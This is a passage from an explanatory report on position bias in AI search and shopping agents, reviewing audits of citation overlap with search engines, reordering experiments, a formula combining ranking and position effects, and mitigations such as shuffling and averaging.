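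With so few cases, the test would often miss even a fairly large effect. If the agent's true rate of endorsing the recommendation were 77% when the pages were at the top and 67% elsewhere, a test of this size would detect the difference only about one time in six. A difference between two ranks would have to be about 27 percentage points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

The first set shows almost no difference between the top and bottom of the list, but the margin of error is about 18 points either way. Both sets have their lowest rate in the middle, as one would expect if the model used the middle of the list less, but this could easily be chance too.

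The test also treats the three ranks as separate samples, although the same tasks appear at each. Running each task several times and reporting the flip rate would be more informative.

The number of different misleading pages had a clearer effect. With one, two and three pages from the first set, the agent endorsed the recommendation in 39%, 55% and 77% of cases. In another condition, repeating a single source made little difference, but in the earlier experiment on contradictory tables, repeating a social media user's table made all 13 models prefer it. The two tasks were very different, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

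The result also doesn't contradict *Synthetic Web*. *Synthetic Web* involved an agent that saw snippets and had to open an article to read it, while the search tool used by Chen and colleagues returned page text with the results when available. Their agent didn't have to decide separately whether to open a page, so order could affect only whether it kept searching and what it believed. An agent that believes a misleading page wherever it appears would do badly in both experiments. An agent that relies on the top result would also do badly in both, but it should do better in Chen and colleagues' experiment when the misleading pages are at the bottom.

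### Shopping agents and human shoppers

In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) separated the decision to inspect a product from the decision to choose it. They ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models at different levels of reasoning effort and compared the agents' behavior with field data on human shoppers.

The agents inspected more listings than people did. Like people, they were less likely to inspect listings further down, but the effect was smaller. One likely reason is that people tire and value their time, while an agent can easily inspect another product. If so, limiting the number of calls an agent can make might make it behave more like a person.

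Unlike people, the agents were least likely to inspect listings in the middle. In the earlier tests of long lists of passages, models that overlooked the middle had already received the full text. Here the pattern appeared before the agent opened a product's page, so the agent could leave a good product out of the comparison altogether.

A small difference in how often an agent inspects a listing can matter to a seller. If an agent inspects the first listing every time and a middle one 80% of the time, the middle product loses a fifth of its possible sales even if the agent ignores order after that. An effect of order on the final choice would add to that loss or partly offset it.

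Wadi and Ma found that position affected the final choice mainly when the models used less reasoning effort. More effort reduced the disadvantage of middle positions in every model that showed one. Similarly, extended reasoning made the accuracy of two DeepSeek models depend less on position, although that test involved finding answers rather than choosing products.

The paper suggests that a product's visible attributes may matter more than its placement when an agent does the shopping. Whether they do depends on how the company running the agent has configured it. The same model could treat sellers differently in a cheap, fast mode than in a slower one, and the user might not know which mode was in use.

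*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* proposes public dashboards that would show each shopping agent's position biases and its sensitivity to price, ratings and other attributes. Reasoning effort can change those biases, so a dashboard would need to list results separately for each reasoning-effort setting. It should also distinguish products the agent never inspected from products it inspected and rejected.

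### Search services that return different evidence

An agent's choices also depend on what the search service shows it before it opens anything. In a test with 100 difficult questions, the same GPT-5.4 agent answered 25 correctly with Brave, 25 with Tavily and 26 with Firecrawl, but the three search services gave it different evidence.

Brave showed the agent longer snippets and more supporting evidence before the agent opened any page. The agent explored more widely with Firecrawl. Tavily put a larger share of its supporting results in first place, so an agent that strongly favours the top result might do better with Tavily for reasons largely unrelated to the overall quality of its results.

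The three services had similar totals, but the agent did not answer all the same questions correctly with each one. At least one service led to a correct answer on 44 of the 100 questions, compared with 26 for the best single service. Some of this gain may be due to chance, because an agent whose answers vary would also get more questions right in at least one of three runs with the same service. Repeating the test with one service would show how much of the gain comes from using different services.

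Snippet length could change the stage at which order matters. If the snippets for the Marlow 3 are too short to mention the filter, the agent has to open a review to learn about it, and order can affect which one it opens. If they quote the relevant sentences from both the magazine and the laboratory, the agent can answer without opening either, but order could still affect which claim it believes.

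## Observing the citations of deployed AI search systems

Outsiders can rarely change the order of the results that a public AI search product reads, but they can ask the product and an ordinary search engine the same question and compare the links.

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, sent 55,936 queries to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Grok, Copilot and Google's AI Mode, and to the search engines Google and Bing. Most of the queries were topics trending in the United States in July and August 2025, or related questions that Google suggested. The AI products cited 4.3 pages per answer on average, while the search engines listed 10.3. Of all the websites in the data, 38% appeared in both kinds of results, 37% only in AI answers and 25% only in search.

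When an AI product and a search engine returned the same website for a query, the researchers recorded the search engine's rank for it. The website ranked first in 14.53% of the matches with Google and 23.27% of those with Bing. The researchers conclude that AI products prioritise the websites that search engines rank first.

The Google figure is weak support for this, because an even spread over ten results would put 10% of the matches at each rank. Bing's figure is higher, but an even spread would also put a larger share at each rank if a search engine showed fewer results per page. The matches are between websites, not pages, so the AI product may have cited a different page from the one that ranked first. A model that never saw the search engine's order could still favour the same websites because of their text.

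### How much the links overlap

Four other audits compared AI citations with Google's results. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) used 4,706 queries in September 2025. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 11,500 queries on 7 and 8 December 2025, and compared sources for the 7,439 queries where Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini all returned sources. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) used 55,393 trending queries sent to Google between 13 March and 21 April 2026, and 13.7% of them produced an AI Overview. *Navigating the Shift* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 requests for rankings, such as a ranking of the most reliable smartphones.

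Some studies report the Jaccard index, the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across both lists. Two lists of nine pages that share three have an index of 3/15, or 0.2.

| Audit | AI product | Compared with Google's | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirsten and colleagues | AI Overviews | top 10 (websites) | 47% of the AI product's websites |
| Kirsten and colleagues | AI Overviews | top 100 (websites) | 73% of the AI product's websites |
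| Xu and colleagues | AI Overviews | first page (websites) | 70% of the AI product's websites |
| Grossman and colleagues | AI Overviews | first page (pages) | Jaccard index 0.18 |
| Grossman and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | first page (pages) | Jaccard index 0.16 |
| Chen, Wang and colleagues | Perplexity Sonar Pro | top 10 (websites) | Jaccard index 0.15 |
| Chen, Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | top 10 (websites) | Jaccard index 0.04 |

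The figures differ less than they appear to. An index of 0.18 means AI Overviews shared just under three of their roughly nine pages with Google's first page. Short lists also lower the index. An answer that cites four websites, all in Google's top ten, has an index of only 0.4.

Conventional search engines can also have low overlap with each other. Grossman and colleagues measured overlap with Google's results, giving more weight to the top of the list, and scored AI Overviews at 0.23 and Bing at only 0.14.

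Part of the disagreement arises because results change between runs. When Grossman and colleagues ran the same query twice at the same time, the Jaccard index between the two runs was 0.78 for Google Search, 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.46 for Gemini. Kirsten and colleagues repeated their queries after two months and found that the two runs shared 18% of pages for AI Overviews and 45% for ordinary results. An auditor who collects AI answers and search results in different months will therefore find less overlap than there was on any one day.

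### What happens between the search and the answer

Google describes AI Overviews as backed up by top web results. Since 30% of the cited websites were missing from the first page of results, Xu and colleagues infer that AI Overviews don't select sources by Google's ranking. But Google could be using the same ranking for different queries. If the system turns the question about the Marlow 3 into several hidden queries, a review missing from the results for the dog owner's own words could still be at the top for one of the hidden queries.

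To see the hidden queries, Chen and Koudas replayed 651 questions about US home internet through the ChatGPT and Gemini APIs, 13 times up to 7 October 2026. ChatGPT's queries kept 43% of the words in the question. It added the current year to 23% of its queries and a brand the user hadn't named to 28%. Two runs on the same day shared almost no queries, and their cited pages overlapped by 15%.

They then ran the hidden queries through ordinary search engines. Google's top 50 results lacked 97% of the pages ChatGPT had retrieved, and Bing's top 30 lacked 99%. So rewritten queries can't be the main reason for the low overlap in this case. ChatGPT must be using a different index or ranking the pages very differently, but this test doesn't show which.

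The results for Gemini are harder to explain. It uses Google Search, yet 93% of the pages it cited were missing from Google's top 50 for Gemini's own queries. At most 0.6% of cited pages were in Google's top ten for the questions as users would ask them, whereas Grossman and colleagues' index of 0.16 implies a share of roughly a quarter. The two audits used different Gemini models, ten months apart, and very different questions, but nobody has tested whether these differences explain such a large gap.

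A product can also drop pages before they reach the model. Grossman and colleagues found 21 popular publishers, including the *New York Times*, the BBC and Reuters, that both Google Search and AI Overviews returned for at least 20 queries each but Gemini never cited. All of them block Google-Extended, a setting that lets a website opt out of having its content used in Gemini's answers. An auditor who didn't check for this could easily conclude that Gemini didn't cite these publishers because of their articles or names, when its model had probably never received the articles.

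### Two misleading correlations

Suppose Google ranks five reviews of the Marlow 3, and two invented AI products, Alder and Birch, both read all five. The more clearly a review states the battery life, the more often Alder's model cites it, regardless of order. Google happens to rank the clearer reviews higher. Birch re-ranks the reviews before its model reads them. Differences between the five reviews don't affect how often Birch's model cites them, but their order does. It cites the first review it reads in 60% of answers, the second in 50%, and so on down to 20% for the fifth.

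| Review | Google rank | Cited by Alder | Place in Birch's list | Cited by Birch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magazine | 1 | 60% | 2nd | 50% |
| Laboratory | 2 | 50% | 5th | 20% |
| Blog | 3 | 40% | 3rd | 40% |
| Retailer | 4 | 30% | 1st | 60% |
| Forum | 5 | 20% | 4th | 30% |

An auditor sees only the Google ranks and the citation rates. Alder always cites higher-ranked results more often, so the correlation is perfect. For Birch, the correlation is exactly zero. The auditor would probably conclude that Alder favours top results and Birch doesn't, but the reverse is true.

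Reversing the lists the models read would correct the mistake. Alder's citation rates would stay the same, while Birch would cite the retailer's review in 20% of its answers instead of 60%. Running more queries would not correct the mistake, because the auditor would still be using Google's order in place of Birch's.

### Audits that could see the list

Some products disclose the pages they retrieved, though not always completely. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 14,000 answers from March and April 2025, along with their search logs. Perplexity's models listed a median of ten websites and cited five. OpenAI's GPT-4o models listed two and cited two, which would mean they used nearly everything they retrieved. Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trimmed the logs, because 7% of the GPT-4o models' citations weren't in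 them.

The ChatGPT logs that Chen and Koudas collected in 2026 look more complete. They list 26 pages per question, of which ChatGPT cited three, and they include all 22,315 web addresses it cited. Each search also returned its pages in ranked order, so the researchers could compare citations with ChatGPT's own ranking instead of Google's.

ChatGPT cited 43.8% of the pages it ranked first, 12.2% of those at ranks 6 to 10 and 3.5% of those at ranks 11 to 20. A comparison with Google's rankings would have missed almost all of this decline, because so few of the pages ranked in Google. ChatGPT resembles Birch in this respect. But these logs, like any others, can't show how much of the decline is due to position.

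Chen and Koudas therefore ran a separate experiment with the models behind the two products. For each of 100 questions, they took eight sources that a product had retrieved and gave them to that product's model in all eight rotations, with web search turned off. Each source consisted of a title and the three paragraphs closest to the question. ChatGPT's model cited the same source in 60% of answers when the source came first and 43% when it came last, a difference of 17.6 points before rounding (95% confidence interval 15.1 to 20.3). Gemini's model cited sources at nearly the same rate in every position.

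These results allow a rough estimate of how much of ChatGPT's decline is due to position. In the experiment, moving a source from last to first about doubled its odds of being cited. In ChatGPT's own lists, the odds were about 5.6 times as high at rank 1 as at ranks 6 to 10. If the same doubling applied to ChatGPT, position would account for about 40% of that difference on a logarithmic scale, and differences between the pages would account for the rest. The real share could be quite different, because ChatGPT's lists were longer and the model may have received different text from each page.

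The experiment also varied the rank labels displayed beside sources. Some lists had no labels, some had labels that matched the order, and others had labels assigned independently of the order. Comparing these versions could have separated the effect of a source's label from the effect of its position in the text, but the paper reports one position effect for all three versions combined.

The models were GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which are small and cheap. The questions came from companies that use the researchers' monitoring platform, not from a sample of real users. Larger models in the consumer apps could behave differently.

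### A large gap in the logs and a small effect

Selvam and Ghosh had fuller access because they built the system themselves. Their agent combined GPT-5.4 with Exa, a search service that returned five results per call. They recorded everything the agent read while answering 129 everyday questions. It cited 85.1% of documents that first appeared at rank 1, 66.0% at rank 2, 54.0% at rank 3, 49.8% at rank 4 and 42.8% at rank 5.

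They then chose 113 pairs of documents, each pair from the same search and supporting the same fact. They replayed each recorded conversation with the two documents swapped and had the model write a new answer. A document was 7.9 percentage points more likely to be cited in the higher position, but this difference was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. In 56 more pairs, the effect was zero, with a margin of error of ±5.4 points.

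Selvam and Ghosh contrast the 7.9-point effect of swapping with the 42.3-point gap between ranks 1 and 5. This exaggerates the difference, because most swaps move a document by fewer than four places. A fairer comparison is the average gap between two ranks chosen at random, which is about 20 points based on the five citation rates. The effect of swapping is still much smaller than that, so this agent is more like Alder. Most of its preference for top results seems to come from the documents themselves or from the queries that found them.

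The two experiments needn't conflict. ChatGPT's smaller model lost 17.6 points over seven places, whereas a typical swap among five results moves a result about two places. Selvam and Ghosh's agent also cited often, with a median of 29 citation markers across six documents, so a document that moved down still had other chances to be linked.

*Navigating the Shift* includes a looser test of GPT-4o, which ranked products or firms using search extracts in shuffled order. Shuffling moved well-known names by an average of 2.30 places and obscure ones by 4.15. When the researchers told the model to use only the extracts, these averages fell to 1.52 and 0.46. They describe the rankings of well-known names as highly stable, but if the lists had ten entries, two unrelated rankings would differ by only 3.3 places on average. The researchers also give no figure for repeated runs with the extracts in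 the same order, and they measured changes in the answer's ranking, not in its citations.

### The access needed for a proper test

An outside auditor first needs the list of results the model read, in order and with their text, after the product has merged, re-ranked and filtered them. Strauss and colleagues propose that every provider supply a standard record of the queries, the retrieved pages, the re-ranking and the citations, with a fixed identifier for each page. Such a record would show Birch's true order. Auditors should check that the record contains every cited page, although one that passes this check can still omit pages that the model read but didn't cite.

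The auditor must also be able to change the order of the results. The company could provide an interface that accepts a recorded list in a new order and runs it through the same model, instructions and settings as the public product. Or it could shuffle the results for a small share of real queries and release the records, much as Expedia showed some users hotels in random order. Shuffling real queries would test the product as people use it, but the auditor would have to trust the company to shuffle properly.

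Neither reordering experiment had this kind of access to a public product. Chen and Koudas could supply results to the right models, but with their own instructions and format. Selvam and Ghosh could replay whole conversations, but only with their own agent.

*What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) analyzed 160,860 citation records and found that the app and the website of the same product drew on systematically different sets of sources. A test run through a programming interface might therefore not reflect how the app behaves.

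The auditor would also need permission to run many queries. When Selvam and Ghosh regenerated answers from identical inputs, 15% of the decisions about whether to cite a document changed. Chen and Koudas used 4,800 answers per model to measure the position effect to within about three points.

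## How trust in rank combines with a biased index

A search engine can favour a publisher by returning its pages more often (retrieval bias) or by placing them higher when it does return them (ordering bias). Ordering bias affects citations only if the model's choice depends on position, while retrieval bias affects them either way, because the model can't cite a page it never received.

### Retrieval bias and ordering bias

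In *Quantifying Search Bias* (2017), Kulshrestha, Zafar and colleagues measured how much of the political bias in Twitter's search results came from the tweets themselves and how much from the ranking. For a week in December 2015, during the US presidential primaries, they ran 25 political searches every ten minutes and saved the top 20 tweets. They also collected the 8.2 million tweets containing the search terms. They scored each tweet from −1 (Republican) to +1 (Democratic) based on its author's apparent political leaning.

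The input bias is the average score of all the matching tweets. The output bias is a weighted average of the scores on the results page, with more weight on higher-ranked tweets. In a list of five, the weights would be about 46%, 26%, 16%, 9% and 4%. The ranking bias is the difference between the two.

| Search | Input bias | Ranking bias | Output bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders | +0.55 | +0.16 | +0.71 |
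| Chris Christie | +0.27 | −0.41 | −0.14 |
| republican debate | +0.27 | +0.26 | +0.53 |
| rep debate | +0.40 | −0.09 | +0.31 |

Most of the Democratic lean in the results for Sanders was already in the matching tweets. For Christie, the ranking turned a Democratic lean into a slight Republican one. The last two searches refer to the same event, but their results leaned by quite different amounts. An AI system that writes its own queries can therefore inadvertently change the bias of its sources.

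"Ranking bias" here includes selection as well as order, because Twitter's ranking also chose which 20 tweets to show. If it had picked mostly Republican tweets and then shuffled them, the measure would still show a ranking bias. Reporting the unweighted average bias of the 20 tweets would separate the two effects. Selection would account for the gap between the input bias and this average, and order would account for the gap between this average and the output bias. The weights are also an assumption about human readers, so a reordering test would have to supply those for a language model.

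In an audit of four web search engines, which results an engine selected mattered much more than how it ordered them. For *The Role of Search Engines in the Amplification and Suppression of LGBTIQ+*, Rönnback, Emmery and colleagues (2025) sent about 1,300 queries to Google, Bing, Yandex and Mojeek from Britain, Germany and France in spring 2024. They counted results from websites that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, considers untrustworthy. The average first page had 0.1 such results on Bing, 0.3 on Google, 1.9 on Yandex and 2.9 on Mojeek.

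For queries about topics, Rönnback and colleagues found no consistent tendency for untrustworthy or politically slanted websites to rank higher within the first ten results. For queries about individuals, they found slight tendencies that varied by engine and country. If a model had read these pages, its trust in rank would probably have mattered less than which engine it used. Opposite biases on different queries could still have cancelled out in the averages.

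The wording of the query mattered too. On Yandex, websites with a record of disinformation made up 2% of results for neutral queries about topics and 14% for hostile ones. On Google, the figures were 0.1% and 1.4%.

Rönnback and colleagues also mention earlier research that found a political bias by rank only beyond the first ten results. A system that reads only ten results would never read the later ones, so for that system a bias in their order becomes a bias in retrieval.

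### A formula for the combined effect

Suppose the same *k* sources appear in every list and the system always cites exactly one of them. Let *r*ₚ be the share of lists in which a publisher holds position *p*, and *w*ₚ the share of answers that cite whatever is in position *p*. If the model chooses by position alone, the publisher's share of citations is

share = Σ *r*ₚ*w*ₚ

Suppose the magazine comes first in 70% of lists, second in 20% and third in 10%. If the model cites the first result 60% of the time, the second 25% and the third 15%, the magazine's share of citations is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 48.5%. The table adds possible figures for the other two reviews.

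| Publisher | First | Second | Third | Share of citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magazine | 70% | 20% | 10% | 48.5% |
| Laboratory | 20% | 50% | 30% | 29.0% |
| Blog | 10% | 30% | 60% | 22.5% |

The *r*ₚ add up to 1 because the publisher is always somewhere in the list, and the *w*ₚ add up to 1 because the system always cites one source. The formula can therefore also take this form:

share = 1/*k* + Σ (*r*ₚ − 1/*k*)(*w*ₚ − 1/*k*)

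We can check the formula by multiplying out the brackets. The sum becomes Σ *r*ₚ*w*ₚ − 1/*k* − 1/*k* + 1/*k*, and adding the 1/*k* in front leaves Σ *r*ₚ*w*ₚ. For the magazine, the three products are about 0.098, 0.011 and 0.043. Together they add 15.2 percentage points to its equal share of 33.3%.

The magazine's share stays at 33.3% if it appears in each position equally often, which makes every first bracket zero, or if the model cites each position equally often, which makes every second bracket zero. The share therefore changes only if ordering bias and the position effect occur together. Halving either one halves the magazine's gain to 7.6 points, and halving both cuts it to 3.8.

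The magazine is cited 48.5% of the time, still well below the 70% of lists in which it comes first. A model that always cited the first result would cite the magazine 70% of the time, so a model's citations follow the search engine's first choice more closely when it trusts rank more.

The magazine's share also depends on how citation rates vary by position. If the model cites the first result 40% of the time, the middle one 20% and the last one 40%, the magazine's share is only 36%. A publisher with the reverse record, last in 70% of lists and first in 10%, would also get 36%.

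The earlier experiment with five hotels suggests the possible range. Suppose a hotel came first in 70% of lists, second in 20% and third in 10%. With the position effect pooled across the 12 models, it would get about 21.7% of recommendations instead of 20%. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, which strongly favoured the first hotel, it would get about 33%.

The *w*ₚ must come from a reordering test, not from ordinary logs. Multiplying the averages assumes that the position effect is no stronger on questions where the magazine comes first than on other questions. If the magazine tends to come first when the three reviews are nearly equal, and the model relies most on position in those cases, the magazine's share will be higher than the formula predicts.

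An equal share isn't necessarily fair either. If the magazine has the best review for most questions, it should get more than a third of the citations.

The formula needs one more factor when a publisher is sometimes missing from the list:

share = *a* × Σ *r*ₚ*w*ₚ

Here *a* is the fraction of lists that include the publisher, and *r*ₚ now covers only those lists. If the magazine appears in half the lists, its share falls from 48.5% to about 24%. If *a* is zero, the share is zero regardless of the other values.

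### Adding a preference for the name

The model may also like or dislike the magazine's name. Suppose the name multiplies the odds of a citation by *g*. In position *p*, the chance that the system cites the magazine becomes

*gw*ₚ / (*gw*ₚ + 1 − *w*ₚ)

With the same figures for ranking and position as before, the magazine's share is:

| | Name has no effect | Name doubles the odds | Name halves the odds |
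|---|---|---|---|
| Model ignores position | 33.3% | 50.0% | 20.0% |
| Model favours the top, random order | 33.3% | 47.0% | 21.8% |
| Model favours the top, search order | 48.5% | 63.1% | 33.7% |

A preference for the magazine's name strengthens its advantage from the ranking, and together they bring it close to two-thirds of the citations. Shuffling the results would reduce its share to 47%, removing only part of its advantage.

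A bias against the magazine's name can almost exactly offset its advantage from the ranking. The magazine then gets 33.7% of citations, so an auditor who looked only at shares would find almost nothing wrong. If the developer shuffled the results to make them fair, the magazine's share would fall to about 22%.

In *The Popular Get More Popular*, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) measured the effect of a name with position balanced. They gave four models five product pages to rank. On one page, they changed the names, including the brand, the product and the web address, but kept the rest of the text the same. Across 24 questions from the Italian market, that page had an average rank of 3.21 under its real names and 3.65 under invented ones. The real names raised the page by 0.44 places, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.23 to 0.69. Three rewrites that kept the facts but changed the style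 raised it by only about 0.02 places on average.

Whether a brand was known seemed to matter more than how popular it was. When every page used an invented product name, less popular real brands ranked 0.19 places above invented brands, but more popular real brands did not rank significantly above less popular ones.

A well-known name can also affect retrieval. In a separate set of 19,200 answers, Monaco and colleagues checked whether the brands GPT-5.5 mentioned had appeared in its first search queries. For travel, this was true of 45% of mentions of the most popular fifth of brands and 7% of mentions of the least popular fifth. For insurance, the figures were 8% and 1%, and there was no significant difference for sport or for fashion and beauty. A well-known travel company may therefore be more likely both to be searched for by name and to be chosen from the results.

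### Offsetting one bias with another

Some developers might try to correct a model's bias by changing what it retrieves. In *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025) tested this with embedders, models that turn texts into lists of numbers so software can find passages close in meaning to a question. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers using retrieved text. Each question had acceptable answers on both sides. For example, a question asking for a famous athlete could be answered with a man or a woman. The system retrieved only one document, so order had no effect.

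The researchers trained embedders with different biases and connected 20 of them for each type of question to six language models. The results roughly followed a straight line:

*R* = *sE* + *L*

*R* is the bias of the answers, *E* is the bias of the retrieved documents, *L* is the model's bias without any document, and *s* is how strongly the retrieved documents affect the model's answers. All three biases run from −1 to +1. The full version also has a term for other influences.

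The embedder that produced balanced answers was usually biased. Three Llama models named men and women equally often only when the retrieved documents favoured women by 0.32 to 0.38. On political questions, Llama 405B gave balanced answers when retrieval was almost neutral (0.04), while Mistral 7B did so only when the documents favoured conservative views by 0.53. The two models had the same liberal bias without documents (−0.81), so much of the difference must come from how strongly each responded to the documents.

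The correction reduced retrieval quality only slightly. The original embedder scored 0.526 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the relevance of the top result. The embedders that balanced the answers scored 0.519 to 0.528 for gender and 0.481 to 0.526 for politics.

A neutral search engine therefore doesn't guarantee neutral answers, and a biased one can sometimes produce them. But the search bias needed to balance the answers depends on the model, so a developer who switched from Mistral to Llama 405B and kept the same embedder would overcorrect. Someone also has to decide what balance means. An even split between men and women is a simple target for naming athletes, but there is no equally simple target for how often a system should cite each publisher.

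### When trust in rank is reasonable

If a search engine usually puts better pages first, a page's position is evidence of its quality, and a model that ignores position loses that evidence.

Suppose two reviews disagree about whether the Marlow 3 has a washable filter, and the search engine puts the correct one first 80% of the time. In half of such cases the texts make it fairly clear which review to believe, and a model judging by the texts alone is right 95% of the time. In the other half the texts offer little evidence, and it is right 55% of the time. A model that ignores rank is therefore right in 75% of all cases, and one that always picks the first result is right in 80%. A model that relies on the texts when they are clear, and on the ranking when they aren't, is right in 87.5%, which is 12.5 percentage points more than the model that ignores rank.

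The benefit depends on the ranking:

| How often the correct review comes first | Accuracy ignoring rank | Accuracy using rank in unclear cases |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75% | 87.5% |
| 50% | 75% | 72.5% |
| 20% | 75% | 57.5% |

In this example, using rank helps if the correct review comes first more than 55% of the time. It does slight harm if the ranking is random, and a lot of harm if the ranking usually puts the wrong review first.

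The calculation assumes that the engine and the model make independent mistakes. If both favor confident phrasing, the ranking adds little information beyond the text the model has already read. The ranking criteria also matter. Trust in rank is easier to defend for choosing which pages to read than for deciding which claim to believe, because two reviews that contradict each other about the filter can be equally relevant to the question. Even a very good engine's ranking may then be little help in telling which one is right.

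A ranking becomes less informative when the company that produces it earns money from the order. *Querying with Conflicts of Interest* (Aryal, Termehchy and Winslett, 2026) analyses this with game theory. In its example, a shop sells one pair of headphones for $25.20 and another for $39.99. The shop earns an extra commission *c* if it lists the more expensive pair first, and suffers a loss *L* if the order leaves the shopper dissatisfied.

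Suppose the commission is $2 and the loss from an unhappy shopper is $5. Listing the more expensive pair first for a shopper who wants a low price would lose the shop $3, so it lists the cheaper pair first. If the commission rises to $6, listing the more expensive pair first earns the shop $1 even when the shopper is unhappy. The shop will then list that pair first for everyone, regardless of what they asked for.

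A shop's profit motive doesn't make its ranking useless as long as the shop has more to lose from unhappy customers than it gains from biased results. When Aryal and colleagues searched a real shopping site for headsets under $19, the second result cost $21, but the others on the first page were within the limit.

Their model assumes that each side knows what the other stands to gain, but an AI system usually doesn't know the commission and can't infer it from the list. The system's developer could check a sample of each search service's rankings to estimate how informative the service is, and adjust the system's reliance on rank accordingly.

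Manipulation can make a search engine's ranking misleading even when the engine's operator is honest. In Shah and Ozgur's test, a single false article at the top misled most of the agents, so a developer has to consider the worst case as well as the average.

### Whether citations feed back into rankings

AI citations could also change the rankings they came from, much as clicks can. If a system cites the magazine often, more people may visit its review or link to it, and a search engine that treats visits and links as signs of quality might then rank it higher.

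Monaco and colleagues suggest a "rich-get-richer" loop of this kind, but it is a conjecture. They found that the three AI products they audited cited the most popular fifth of brands 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand. They looked at one set of answers and didn't track whether a citation later improved a brand's search ranking. Brands may also be popular because people like their products, which would be a good reason to recommend them.

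Some AI products favour less popular websites than Google does. Zhang and colleagues looked up the websites in their data on Tranco, a list that ranks websites by popularity. The median rank was 713 for ChatGPT and 746 for Google, but 3,805 for Gemini and 3,912 for Copilot. A loop that ran through Gemini might therefore help different websites from one that ran through ChatGPT.

Whether a loop would grow also depends on how the search engine responds to citations. Suppose there are only two reviews, the model cites whichever comes first 70% of the time, and the magazine starts in first place in 60% of lists. The magazine gets 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of the citations. If the engine then put each review first as often as the model had cited it, the magazine would come first in 54% of lists and get about 52% of the next citations, so its lead would fade. If the engine always put the more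 cited review first, the magazine would stay first and get 70% of citations.

A company could test for a loop by choosing at random which of two equally good pages its AI product cites, keeping to that choice for several months, and then comparing the pages' search rankings. Observing that cited pages rise in the rankings wouldn't be enough, because a page that is getting better known for other reasons might gain both citations and rank.

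### Shuffling, averaging and searching more widely

A developer can shuffle the results before the model reads them. Over many questions, each listed publisher then appears in every position equally often, so ordering bias no longer affects its share of citations. But any single answer still depends on the order. With the position effect in the example, the system would still cite the first review listed 60% of the time, and the dog owner could get a different source by asking again.

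How much shuffling harms answer quality depends on whether it happens before or after the system shortens the list of results. In *Towards Fair RAG*, Kim and Diaz (2024) shuffled first, by adding random noise to the ranking scores. They then kept the top five passages and had a model write an answer. They repeated this with 100 rankings per question and averaged the quality of the answers. Their 12 systems combined three search methods with four language models, all now long out of date.

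For two of the seven tasks, the paper gives results for all 12 systems, which makes 24 comparisons at each level of shuffling. Almost completely random rankings lowered answer quality in all 24 comparisons, and significantly in 21. The significant losses ranged from 0.05 to 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The lightest shuffling produced three significant gains and no significant losses.

Kim and Diaz conclude that fairer rankings often do no harm and sometimes help. Their results for light shuffling fit that conclusion, but the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of order, because shuffling also changed which passages were in the top five. Heavy shuffling probably did harm mainly by replacing useful passages with useless ones. Shuffling after the top five were selected would keep the same passages and avoid that loss. When Cuconasu and colleagues selected real search results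 first and then randomized their order, accuracy did not differ significantly from accuracy with the results in search order.

More even rankings also led to more even use of the sources. Kim and Diaz measured use by having another model judge whether each passage supported the answer, rather than by counting links. The average number of supporting passages fell as the rankings became more even. They warn that if publishers were paid for their contributions, heavy shuffling could reward some whose pages were irrelevant.

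Averaging evens out chance variation between individual answers. The system answers the same question with the search results in several orders and combines the answers, so rotating ten results through every position takes ten times as much reading as a single run.

Averaging can also make citations less even. In an earlier example, the system cited the magazine 90% of the time when it came first and 60% when it came second, and otherwise cited the laboratory. Shuffling gives the magazine 75% of the citations and the laboratory 25%. If the system averages over both orders and cites the source with more support, the magazine gets every citation. That is a good result if the magazine's text is better, but if the model merely prefers the magazine's name, averaging has made that bias worse.

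When the sources are equally good, averaging produces a tie. The system could then cite all of them or pick one at random.

Shuffling and averaging both discard any information about quality in the ranking, which lowered accuracy by 12.5 points in the filter example. A developer could keep that information by shuffling the texts and showing the engine's original rank beside each one. The model could then use rank as evidence without favouring a page because of its place in the text. It might still rely too much on the displayed rank, so the developer would have to test for that too.

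Retrieving more results helps pages that rank just below the cutoff, but the added competitors reduce the benefit. Suppose a page appears in 20% of lists of ten and 60% of lists of twenty. If every listed page had an equal chance of receiving the single citation, the page's share of citations would rise only from 2% to 3%. Longer lists also take more time to read, and GPT-3.5-Turbo overlooked more in them in the earlier test, although newer models may do better.

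Adding a second search engine can bring in pages that the first one lacks, but it can also bring in less trustworthy ones. Based on figures from Rönnback and colleagues, combining the first page of results from Google with the first page from Mojeek would give about 3.2 untrustworthy results in 20 if none of the results overlapped, compared with 0.3 in ten from Google alone.

Users can also change what the system retrieves by describing their needs. When Monaco and colleagues added a short description of a buyer who wanted to spend as little as possible, the link between a brand's popularity and how often the models mentioned it weakened by about 18%. The system also used somewhat different sources, partly because it searched for different things.

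None of this helps the owner who timed her Marlow 3's battery for two years if the index doesn't contain her page. Her page would be missing from the list however it was ordered, and from any longer list drawn from the same index. The system can cite her page only if the search engine adds it to its index, the system uses another index that contains it, or the dog owner supplies the address.
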